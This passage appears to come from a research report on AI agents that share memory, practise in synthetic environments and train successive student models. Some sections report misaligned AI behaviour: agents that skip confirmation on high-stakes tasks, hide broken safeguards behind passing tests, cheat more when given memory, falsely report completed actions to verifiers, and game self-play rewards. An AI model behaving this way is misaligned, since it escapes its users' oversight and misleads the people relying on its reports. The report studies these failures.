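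The quality of the experience may matter more than its quantity or source. ShareMem's lessons for web browsing came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with an AI agent's own attempts at the same tasks, including its mistakes, ShareMem's score fell from 46.6% to 40.7%, while the score of the version without sharing fell from 41.9% to 40.4%. The advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3, so most of what the agents had gained from each other was, in effect, knowledge from the human demonstrations.

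Selecting the better attempts may recover some of this. In another experiment, agents started with empty memories and stored only attempts that got enough steps right. With a threshold of 50%, agents that shared scored 0.7 points higher than agents that didn't. With a threshold of 90%, they scored 2.8 points higher. Much of that increase came from lower scores among the agents that didn't share. The stricter threshold left them with few lessons, and sharing again helped by filling the gaps.

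Poor retrieval can also make a good library less useful. *SkillsVote* (2026) measured average gains and losses per task on the hard part of Terminal-Bench 2.0. When agents saw a growing library directly, gains averaged 3.3 points and losses 6.7. When a selection step picked skills to suit the task, gains and losses both averaged 6.0 points. With a library built beforehand, the same step raised gains from 11.3 to 15.3 points and cut losses from 3.3 to 2.0. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also found that skills help less when agents have to find them in a large collection. Still, searching for skills and adapting them to the task raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 57.7% to 65.5%, a bigger gain than most of those above.

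### Lessons that mislead

A note can be false from the start. One of the island agents recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried again from a different height and succeeded, which allowed it to build in new ways. An agent that trusts such a note never tries again, and in a shared pool, one agent's mistake could stop all the others from trying. Cloos and colleagues found that deleting a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance.

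Other lessons are true but don't apply. Hu and colleagues tested a version of ShareMem that also showed agents other users' preferences, with labels and an instruction not to treat them as the current user's. Agents still applied the wrong person's preferences in about 3% of the failures they examined, and in 11% for one model on the coding test. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the environment changes but an agent keeps using a procedure that worked before.

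Lessons from harmless exchanges can also carry over to tasks where they are dangerous. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. Another agent learned from a legitimate test repair and later hid broken safeguards behind passing tests. Better models did not solve this. On a benchmark that rewards cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. These experiments mostly used one family of models and gave each agent its own memory, but a shared memory pool would presumably pass such lessons to agents that never saw the original request.

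A bad lesson can be hard to remove once it is in use. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents imitate the incorrect records they retrieve, make new errors, and store those as well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between old errors that only affect behaviour and those that are also carried into new lessons, which remain after the original is deleted. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) found that removing faulty skills afterwards did not fully restore performance, and recommends testing every skill before adding it to the library. XferAgent records which lessons were in the prompt when an agent wrote a new one, which would help its operators find lessons derived from a bad one.

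### Can notes replace practice?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that any improvement in note-taking will be enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and then writes notes for another beginner, who reads them, tries to play, and adds more. Patel argues that however many students contribute, no text would let the last one play well on the first attempt. At some point the experience has to go "into the brain", which for an AI means into its weights. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

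*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay online by March 2026, answers a similar argument that Patel made in 2025. The essay proposes that a model finish each task by writing a few short memories, which stay in its context permanently, and detailed documentation that it can look up later. The essay argues that if this works badly today, it is because models are still poor at judging what a fresh copy of themselves would need to know. Developers could train this ability directly by having one copy write notes for another and rewarding the first for how well the second does.

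The essay also estimates how long a model could keep adding such notes before running out of room. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that for its current task. If it completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the remaining 500,000 tokens fill up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit and compress the notes. People need to change their brains to learn partly because they can hold so little in mind at once, and a model with a very large context may not have that problem.

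In an exchange that included no experiments, commenters on the essay replied that looking things up isn't the same as being skilled. They said a language model can learn the rules of chess from its prompt but can't learn to play like the best humans that way. The author answered that a model can already play an invented game after reading its rules, and would improve if it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them.

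The results in this section support parts of both positions. The island experiment showed that notes can pass on techniques, and the group experiment suggests that sharing tools can produce large gains. Written advice mostly adds a few points, and those gains depend on the reader already having the underlying skill. Unlike Patel's students, a language model has usually had a great deal of practice before it reads its first note. The saxophone argument therefore applies most strongly to abilities the model did not learn in pretraining.

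Tools weaken the argument further, because an agent can pass on a tool that does part of the work even if it can't teach the skill. An agent that plays chess badly could write a chess program and leave it in the library, and the next agent could use it to win its first game. This works where an agent can turn the skill into code and test it. It is much less promising for skills like an editor's sense of what will interest an audience, which is closer to what Patel has in mind.

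## Generating artificial tasks and experience for other agents

Agents can only share lessons from tasks they have attempted, and somebody has to supply those tasks. People still do much of this work by hand. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for AI developers. In these environments, models learn skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that experts have been paid billions of dollars for questions and example answers.

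AI models can also produce the practice material themselves. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), reports from five Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, show that synthetic data is now central to how they train agents with reinforcement learning. The developers haven't released the data or explained in detail how they made it, so the costs and failures are easier to see in research projects.

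### The production line

To build an agent that can manage hotel bookings, a developer can have a model propose a task, such as moving a guest's stay by two nights without losing a discount. The model then either writes a small booking system with invented guests or generates the system's responses itself. An agent attempts the task many times, a verifier judges each attempt, and another agent trains on the attempts that pass. In reinforcement learning, the developer usually keeps the failures too and uses the verifier's judgments as rewards.

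Every stage can go wrong. The task may be impossible because the guest isn't in the database or a bug blocks the change. If the verifier reads only the agent's final message, an agent that writes "Your booking has been moved" will pass even if it moved nothing. A thousand tasks may differ only in the names they use. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that agents can learn habits that work only because the artificial environment differs from the real one.

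*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a way to avoid generating some impossible tasks. Its pipeline draws a graph of the available tools, with a link wherever one tool's output supplies another's input. For example, a search tool might return the booking number that the tool for changing dates needs. Each task is a path through this graph, so no task can depend on a tool that doesn't exist or on a number the agent can't get.

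### How much a verifier lets through

Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones. The table compares this case with a harder set of tasks, where only 3% of attempts are correct.

| Out of 10,000 attempts | 30% correct | 3% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts accepted | 2,850 | 285 |
| Wrong attempts accepted | 700 | 970 |
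| Share of accepted attempts that are correct | 80% | 23% |

The verifier has the same error rates in both columns. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 95/10, or 9.5, but on the harder tasks those odds start out very low. To bring the share of accepted attempts that are correct back to 80%, it would have to accept no more than about 0.7% of wrong attempts. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates would raise the correct share from 23% to 74% if its mistakes were independent, but two verifiers built on the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

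Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. If the developer makes 10,000 attempts at each set, the easier tasks supply ten times as many correct examples, so the student mostly practises what its teacher could already do. (Over several generations of models, shrinking variety can lead to model collapse, which a later section covers.)

### Environments made of code

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 small applications, such as online shops and travel services, starting from 100 popular domain names that people supplied. For each application, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, then a database to support them, then tools for using the database and code for checking the result. The average application had 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

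| Stage | Cost per 100 samples | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and tasks | $0.99 | Too many of one type |
| Databases and sample records | $17.34 | The code doesn't run, or a task lacks the records it needs |
| Tools | $36.55 | Unusual inputs cause errors |
| Checking code | $2.21 | A timeout makes a correct attempt look wrong |
| Total | $57.09 | |

This works out to less than a dollar per application. More than 85% of the databases, records and programs ran on the first attempt. When one didn't, the pipeline sent GPT-5 the error message and prompted it to fix the problem, up to five times.

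Code that runs can still have bugs. Two other models inspected 100 of the applications, and one reported bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made 14% of tasks impossible by one model's count and 12% by the other's. An impossible task is worse than a wasted one because it penalises the agent for doing the right thing. In EnvScaler, a similar pipeline, about half of the tasks were impossible.

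The students never solved roughly a quarter of the tasks during training. Some of these tasks were presumably blocked and others too hard. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two, and the students learn almost nothing from either.

The best verifier combined code with a language model. The code compared the database before and after each attempt, and GPT-5 used this comparison and the trajectory to judge the attempt. An 8-billion-parameter student trained with this verifier scored 65.9% on BFCLv3, a test of using software tools, compared with 60.0% when trained with the code alone and 55.5% with the language model alone. The combined verifier cost about $1.80 for each training step of up to 1,024 attempts. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 trajectories five times each, its verdict changed on 9% of them, but this doesn't measure how often its verdicts were correct.

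The 3% in the filtering example is realistic for long tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 62% of the tasks that needed one to three tool calls, but 3% of those that needed 11 or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31% of those long tasks. With the verifier from the example, switching the teacher from GPT-5.1 to Claude would raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct from 23% to 81%. A better teacher can therefore improve the data as much as a much stricter verifier can.

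Wang and colleagues trained their students on 526 of the applications, with no practice in real services, and tested them on three outside benchmarks. For comparison, they trained other students on the same tasks but had GPT-5 simulate the applications instead of running their code.

| Student with 8 billion weights | Before training | Simulated by GPT-5 | Run as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
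| τ²-bench, customer service | 26.4% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| MCP-Universe, real online services | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |

Some skill carried over, even to real services, although the student still failed almost nine times out of ten there. The gains were mostly on simple tasks. On BFCLv3, the student improved by 26.7 points on the tasks with the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those with the most. It also got worse at recognising when not to use a tool, probably because the rewards encouraged tool use and penalised refusals.

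The variety of applications used in training mattered a great deal. A smaller student trained on ten applications ended up much worse than it started. Training on 100 produced large gains, and training on 526 produced larger ones.

### Environments simulated by a language model

A language model can also stand in for the environment by reading each action and writing what the agent would see next. This saves the developer from building a working copy of every website. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called DreamGym. Its simulator is a language model with 8 billion weights, trained on recorded steps from real environments and on written explanations of why each action led to its result. At each step it receives the task, the history so far and a few similar past experiences, and reasons about the consequences before writing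 the next screen. It leaves out irrelevant detail, so a shop page becomes a short list of products and buttons.

The same model invents new tasks by modifying the existing ones whose results vary most between attempts. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds once in ten attempts, and zero when it always fails. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, removing this task generator lowered the success rate from 63.9% to 57.3%.

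The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the GRPO method.

| Practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the original environment | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulation only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulation, then 5,000 steps in the original environment | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Simulation followed by a little real practice gave the best results here, with 94% fewer steps in the original environment. It wasn't always better, since with another training method the same model scored about as well on WebShop with 5,000 real steps as with 80,000. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, training took between a fifth and a third of the usual time and computation. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% there, but its results table shows 9% to 15%.

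These figures overstate how much real experience DreamGym replaced, because they leave out the recorded steps used to train the simulator. With a simulator trained on 10,000 of those steps, agents could already score above 50% on WebShop. WebShop and ALFWorld are themselves simulations of a shop and a household, so they are easier to imitate than the real world.

Language models make poor simulators when an action changes many things at once. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict the effect of using a tool, given its code and the current contents of a small application. When nothing should change, the models were right at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new contents correctly in 22% of cases when one or two entries should change, and in 8.5% when three to six should. But it still wrote the correct reply to the agent about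 three-quarters of the time. In the hotel example, the agent would read that the booking had moved while the simulated database recorded something else, and the reward could then be wrong with no visible sign. The test was strict, since one wrong entry counted as a failure, and the models answered without extended reasoning.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a simulator built from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, including search engines, command lines and phone apps. Its larger version has 397 billion weights. An agent that practised in it improved much more when the simulator had instructions for each task, which described the environment's hidden state and specified which errors to introduce and which results to withhold. On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications, the agent's score rose from 32.4% to 36.1% with these instructions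 but fell to 31.5% without them. On MCPMark, a similar benchmark, the agent gained 12 points with the instructions and 3 without them.

For the search experiments, the Qwen team generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 invented but consistent facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it has to search, and it can't later mistake an invented fact for a real one. The team instructed the simulator to show only partial information in search results, which forced the agent to open the full pages.

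The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, where it has to fill in a table with facts from the real web. Training in fictional worlds raised its score from 34.0 to 50.3, while a copy that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same 60 training steps. The agent trained in fictional worlds also opened four pages per task, up from 2.5. The copy opened 1.5, because real search results often contained the answer.

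The agent probably did better because the simulated practice was designed to teach a useful habit, which a live search engine with its summaries cut short might also teach. The comparison doesn't show that simulated search is more realistic than real search. In the team's own accuracy test, search was the hardest environment to simulate, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* scored only 37.8 out of 100 on it.

### Worlds generated as video

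Agents that act in three-dimensional spaces need images to practise on. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text description or a picture and updates the view as the agent presses keys and moves the mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that DeepMind has tested both in these worlds and in ordinary video games. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that learned mainly from recordings of people playing. It needed this real experience, since Gemini Pro without it completed only 7% of the tasks in the training environments.

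To give the agent further practice, one Gemini model proposes a task based on the scene. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 counts as success. DeepMind adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings.

DeepMind first tried this in ASKA, a commercial Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. Only the tasks and scores were artificial. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players. But a Gemini scorer provided both the training signal and the final scores, so the agent may have partly learned how to get high scores from it. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which people guided the trained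 agent through the early part of the game. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

With Genie 3, the world was artificial too. The agent practised in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then took tests in generated natural landscapes. It improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tests.

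So the agent learned something more general than the layout of particular streets. But Genie 3 also generated the test worlds, so any mistakes in how it depicts movement or objects would appear in both training and testing. The tasks mostly involved navigating to something, which requires less accurate physics than picking it up. DeepMind didn't test the agent on a robot, so this experiment provides no evidence of transfer to the physical world.

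### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls synthetic data "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He bases this on what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. A simulated robot's motors won't have the exact friction and wear of a real robot's, and no simulator can generate data on what a particular person is thinking. Sutton concludes that agents have to keep learning from the world itself, because something unexpected will always happen.

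Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at Oak Lab, added that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth making. A developer who wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who knew what the training data should look like, unless the drone learned from its own flights. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, gave the counterexample of self-driving cars, which some companies have trained mainly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and had presumably corrected them repeatedly after comparing them with real driving.

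Agents that practised in invented applications and fictional worlds got better at using real online services and searching the real web, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. A simulation can evidently teach a useful habit without copying the world accurately. But all of these successes were in software, where an action is a few words or a click, and Sutton's hardest cases, physical wear and other people's thoughts, remain almost untested.

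The results fit a weaker version of the objection much better, that simulation still depends on real experience. DreamGym needed recorded steps to build its simulator and usually worked best with some real practice at the end. The Qwen team needed millions of real interactions, and its agents still gained little without detailed instructions for each task. Javed himself accepts that agents should learn from simulators, as long as the agents build the simulators from their own experience and correct them when they are wrong. The simulators in these experiments partly meet the first condition, since they learned from recorded experience, though it came from other agents. They don't meet the second, because people decide when to retrain them.

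Javed's point about human expertise is partly out of date, because a list of 100 domain names was enough to start a pipeline that produced 1,000 applications. People still designed the pipeline and chose the rewards that seem to have made the students worse at refusing. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that a large group of AI agents could eventually take over this work by noticing which skills they lack and building environments to practise them. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies of an agent into 1,000 wars.

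It is less clear what generated experience can do for the best models. GPT-5 built its applications for much weaker students, so the result looks like weaker models catching up to a stronger one. Training in the fictional worlds raised the WideSearch score of a student with 35 billion weights by 16 points and that of a student with 397 billion by 4, though the larger student had less room to improve because it started at 70. Generated experience may mostly transfer existing knowledge from the generating model or the people who instructed it.

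Tasks with a reliable test, such as the broken programs described earlier, are different, because a correct repair will pass the original tests even if the model that set the task couldn't have made it. The only equivalent test for a simulated drone that navigates by echoes would be to build the drone and fly it.

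## Whether gains grow when each student becomes the next teacher

An agent that has improved by repairing broken programs can write new broken programs, repair those and train again. Each student then becomes the next teacher, and in principle this can go on indefinitely. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether each round's gain is larger than the one before.

Suppose the first round adds g points to a score and every later round adds r times as much as the last. (This is a different r from the one in the test by Davidson and colleagues, which compares output with total effort.) If r is below 1, the total gain approaches

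g / (1 − r)

In the earlier example of the time-zone agent and its students, g was 10 points and r was 0.5, so the total gain could never pass 20. If r is 1, every round adds g points and the total has no limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. So a loop is self-amplifying only if r is at least 1.

Two or three rounds are rarely enough to tell whether gains are shrinking or holding steady. If each gain is 0.9 times the previous one (r = 0.9), the first three gains are 10, 9 and 8.1 points. If r = 1, they are 10, 10 and 10. Random variation between training runs could easily hide that difference.

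As with the chess ratings described earlier, the scale can also mislead. If a model's score goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, r is 0.5 in percentage points, even though the model halves its errors each time. A model that goes from 1% to 2% to 4% seems to accelerate, but its odds of success roughly double in both rounds. Switching base models can also look like growth, and the switch between Claude models in the Group-Evolving Agents experiment could have had this effect.

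### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Suppose the time-zone agent repairs any given bug in 10% of attempts. If it makes 20 attempts at each bug and runs the tests on all of them, it will repair about 88% of the bugs at least once. Its developers can then train it on the successful attempts, so that it more often repairs a bug on the first try. This method, called expert iteration, uses search or repeated sampling to find better answers than the agent gives in a single attempt, trains the agent to give those answers directly, and then repeats the search with the improved agent.

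On a fixed set of bugs, the gains soon run out. Once the agent repairs 95% of the bugs at the first attempt, making 20 attempts can add at most 5 percentage points. To keep learning, the agent needs harder bugs or a better search method.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the classic case of gains that lasted. It started from random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. Before each move, it used its neural network to guide a search of about 1,600 continuations. Training adjusted the network to favour the moves the search selected and to better predict who would win. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later learned chess and shogi in the same way.

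After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so the network still had a lot to learn from the search.

Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a program can simulate any continuation without error and with little compute. The final position shows who won, so the verifier is always right. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so games never become too easy to learn from. Yet even AlphaGo Zero's gains did not grow over time. Its rating kept rising for a long time, but it rose fastest near the beginning and then slowed.

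### Language models that write their own exercises

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied a similar loop to language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developers keep the reasoning that leads to the right answer. If the model fails, the developers give it the answer and it tries to write reasoning that leads there. They then train the original model on everything they kept, and repeat the process until scores stop rising. On a test of common sense, a model with 6 billion weights trained this way scored close to one about 30 times larger. But people had to supply the questions and answers.

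For coding tasks, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. One model proposes small programs, and Python runs them to find the true result. The same model then tries to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. It gets a higher reward for proposing tasks it rarely solves, but none for tasks it always or never solves.

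A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose 15.2 points, although it saw no mathematics problems during this training. Average scores rose 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models gained more from the loop, but this comparison between models doesn't show whether gains grow from one round to the next. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the others continued to improve.

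*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) runs the loop without a program to check answers. A "challenger" model writes mathematics questions, a "solver" model answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers match the label, since the others are probably too easy or too hard. The table gives average scores on mathematics tests.

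| Solver | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model kept improving for longer, but it gained only 0.4 points in the second round and 0.6 in the third. The paper's main results list the same third-round model at 49.9 instead of 49.1, a 0.8-point discrepancy that is larger than either of those gains.

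The labels also got worse. GPT-4o judged 79% of them correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The challenger was writing harder questions, as intended, and the vote is least reliable on hard questions. A wrong label rewards the solver for repeating a mistake. But wrong labels may not fully explain the decline, because the vote on the third set of questions was still more accurate than a single answer from the third-round solver, which was right about 50% of the time.

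### The generation–verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model could gain by judging its own work. This measure, the generation–verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers the model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose the time-zone agent makes 100 repairs, of which 40 are correct. It approves 36 of the correct ones and 36 of the wrong ones. Half of the approved repairs are correct, compared with 40% of all repairs, so the gap is 10 points. A student that imitates the approved repairs perfectly should be right about 50% of the time. The next round is harder because the remaining wrong repairs are the ones the agent tends to approve. If it now approves 90% of both right and wrong repairs, the gap is zero, and training on the repairs it approves won't improve it. A model can improve itself this way only to the extent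 that it judges answers better than it produces them.

In tests on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in a model with 72 billion weights as in one with 7 billion. Some of the models' accuracy gains came only from learning to put answers in the required format, so Song and colleagues measure the gap separately.

The gap also depends on the task. It was under one point for trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% on the first attempt, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing, even though checking a sudoku is simple in principle. The gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger generator.

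Majority voting is a form of self-judgment with the same limit. If 60% of a model's answers to a question agree, rewarding the majority answer pushes that share towards 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this sharpening in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and show that all the self-derived rewards they analyse tend towards it. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method. When it fell depended mostly on what the model knew at the start, and adjusting the method did little to prevent the fall. Rewards from tasks where checking is easier than solving did not lead to the same collapse, though this evidence is preliminary.

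A model may be too weak to improve by teaching itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with 1 billion weights improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% on logic puzzles, while one with 4 billion improved by almost a third. The paper estimates that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its own judgments are useful for training.

More accurate training data doesn't guarantee continuing gains. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), where a model learns to write spreadsheet formulas, the quality of the formulas it generated for training rose over the rounds, whereas the quality of training data fell in *R-Zero*. The model's score on an unfamiliar set of spreadsheets still stopped improving at about 69% after four rounds. By then the training formulas were about as good as the model could produce, so training on them could improve it only slightly.

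Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 1,250 papers. Self-improvement was strongest with formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, and weakest where models assessed themselves.

### Why loops with exact verifiers also level off

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a self-play loop for 200 rounds in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a fixed set of 3,323 problems. One copy of the model, the solver, tried to prove the problems. For each problem it had not yet proved, a second copy wrote a simpler, related one. The solver attempted both, and Lean checked the proofs. A third copy, whose weights stayed frozen, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity.

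The third copy was there to stop the problem-writer from earning rewards without being useful. When Bailey and colleagues removed it, the writer learned to make problems difficult by joining many alternative conclusions with "or". Such problems grew to more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original set, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems to practise on but proved fewer of the ones that mattered. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which the problem-writer learned to copy the example problems in its prompt.

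Freezing the problem-writer prevents this, but the solver then soon masters everything the writer can produce. The solver's proofs can also lose variety. With one common training method, the solver began to give nearly the same proof on every attempt, so it solved each problem either always or never. The writer gets no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning.

With all three copies working, the loop did better than ordinary reinforcement learning throughout. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once and estimated that it would level off at 67.1%, or at 65.5% without the third copy. The type of curve they chose always levels off, so the fit can't prove that the actual share would.

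Starting with more tasks may raise the score at which agents stop improving, but only slightly. The agents in *SWE-growth* trained until their scores on separate development tasks stopped improving. They reached 32.0% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro when they started from 101 programming tasks, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. Their score on another benchmark, TerminalBench, was lowest with 1,000 tasks. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes how scores can fall if training on a fixed set of tasks continues too long.

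### New abilities or more reliable ones

A loop that only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable must eventually run out of abilities to improve, and r will fall below 1. This limit doesn't apply if the loop creates new abilities that lead to further ones. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will usually fail in a single attempt, but has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has probably just made rare successes more common.

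Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 in models trained with reinforcement learning, which did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models caught up with many. Distillation from a stronger teacher, however, could add new ways of reasoning. Song and colleagues found that repeated self-improvement raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k, perhaps because the model rejected correct but unusual answers. Alibaba's result on AIME problems, described earlier, also fits this view.

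The Lean experiment provides evidence for the other side. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts, while the loop solved almost 10% of them in 8 million. This comparison favors the loop, because Bailey and colleagues chose problems that ordinary training had failed to solve. A second ordinary run, or a longer one, would probably have solved some of them too. The loop's higher estimated ceiling is better evidence. The small model also solved more problems than a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, but the DeepSeek model had four attempts at each problem, while the loop had used roughly 1,900 per problem in total.

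AlphaGo Zero is a clearer example of new ability. It started by playing random moves, which could in theory produce a brilliant game by luck, but this would take far too long to happen in practice. Whether an ability is new therefore depends on whether the model could already find the solution in a practical number of attempts.

Greater reliability can itself lead to new abilities. Suppose a proof needs two unusual steps, and the model finds each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It will find both about once in a million attempts. If it first practises on easier problems until it finds each step half the time, it will find the whole proof in a quarter of its attempts. This only works if the loop keeps supplying problems that teach the missing steps, and if the verifier accepts correct solutions that are unusual. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing different loops. A loop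 that rewards majority answers to a fixed set of questions has little chance of finding anything new, and a proof checker and a changing set of problems improve that chance.

### Has any loop kept r at 1 or above?

The clearest recent test is Schröder's *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026). A model with 4 billion weights writes short Lua programs and predicts each program's output four times. If any prediction is wrong, the program and its true output are added to a growing pool. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the whole pool and writes the next batch. The three rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs, and Schröder ran the experiment four times.

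*SCOPE* (2026) reports another long series, in which a model with 8 billion weights practises open-ended tasks such as research reports and planning. The model's average score rose from 37.7 to 44.8 over six rounds. The table compares the gains in both experiments with those in *R-Zero*.

| Loop | Gain in each round, in points | Rounds where the gain at least matched the previous one |
|---|---|---|
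| *R-Zero*, 4 billion weights | 5.5, 0.4, 0.6, −2.6 | Third |
| *R-Zero*, 8 billion weights | 3.8, 0.9, 0.4 | None |
| *SCOPE* | 2.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | Second |
| Schröder | 0.4, 5.0, 2.9 | Second |

No loop in the table did this twice in a row. After the second round of *SCOPE*, r averaged about 0.65. If r stayed at that level, the score would level off between 45 and 46.

Schröder's second gain was more than ten times the first, but that round also added twice as many programs. The third round doubled the number again and gained less. To test whether it mattered that an improved model had written the programs, Schröder trained the original model once on 2,100 programs it had written itself. It scored 14.6%, compared with 16.7% after three rounds. The difference could be due to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more checked examples rather than a better teacher.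 The original model could also score at least 47.3% when allowed to reason before answering, so the loop had taught it to do a small part of that work without reasoning.

The experiment also shows how the choice of test can distort r. Schröder first used an exam of programs that the original model had failed to predict. The first round appeared to raise the average number of correct answers from 12 to about 115 out of 889. On a new exam not selected this way, the same round gained almost nothing. Some of the original model's failures had been bad luck, so a retrained model would get some of those questions right even if it were no better overall.

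Steady gains may be possible for a while. In *MM-Zero* (2026), the average score of a model with 8 billion weights that works with images and text rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, then to 56.6% after two more. If the averages cover the same tests, the model gained about 1.1 points per round at first and 1.25 later, which would put r close to 1. However, five rounds and a few points are limited evidence. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), agents that search for information gained little or nothing after the second round.

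Gains lasted longest where the verifier was exact and the loop kept producing useful problems just beyond the solver's ability. Under these conditions gains take longer to shrink, but no published loop covered here clearly kept r at 1 or above over several rounds with the base model and the amount of new data held steady. Most experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Frontier developers have much larger models and publish little about their loops, so their results could differ.

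## Errors and hidden traits passed from model to model

When each student becomes the next teacher, its mistakes and habits become training material too. Later models can be worse than the first as a result. This can happen by chance alone, even if every model learns its training data as well as possible.

### Why variety disappears

Suppose a model learns a bell curve from n real measurements, such as adult heights. It uses maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that make those measurements most probable. The model then generates n artificial measurements, a second model learns from those alone, and so on.

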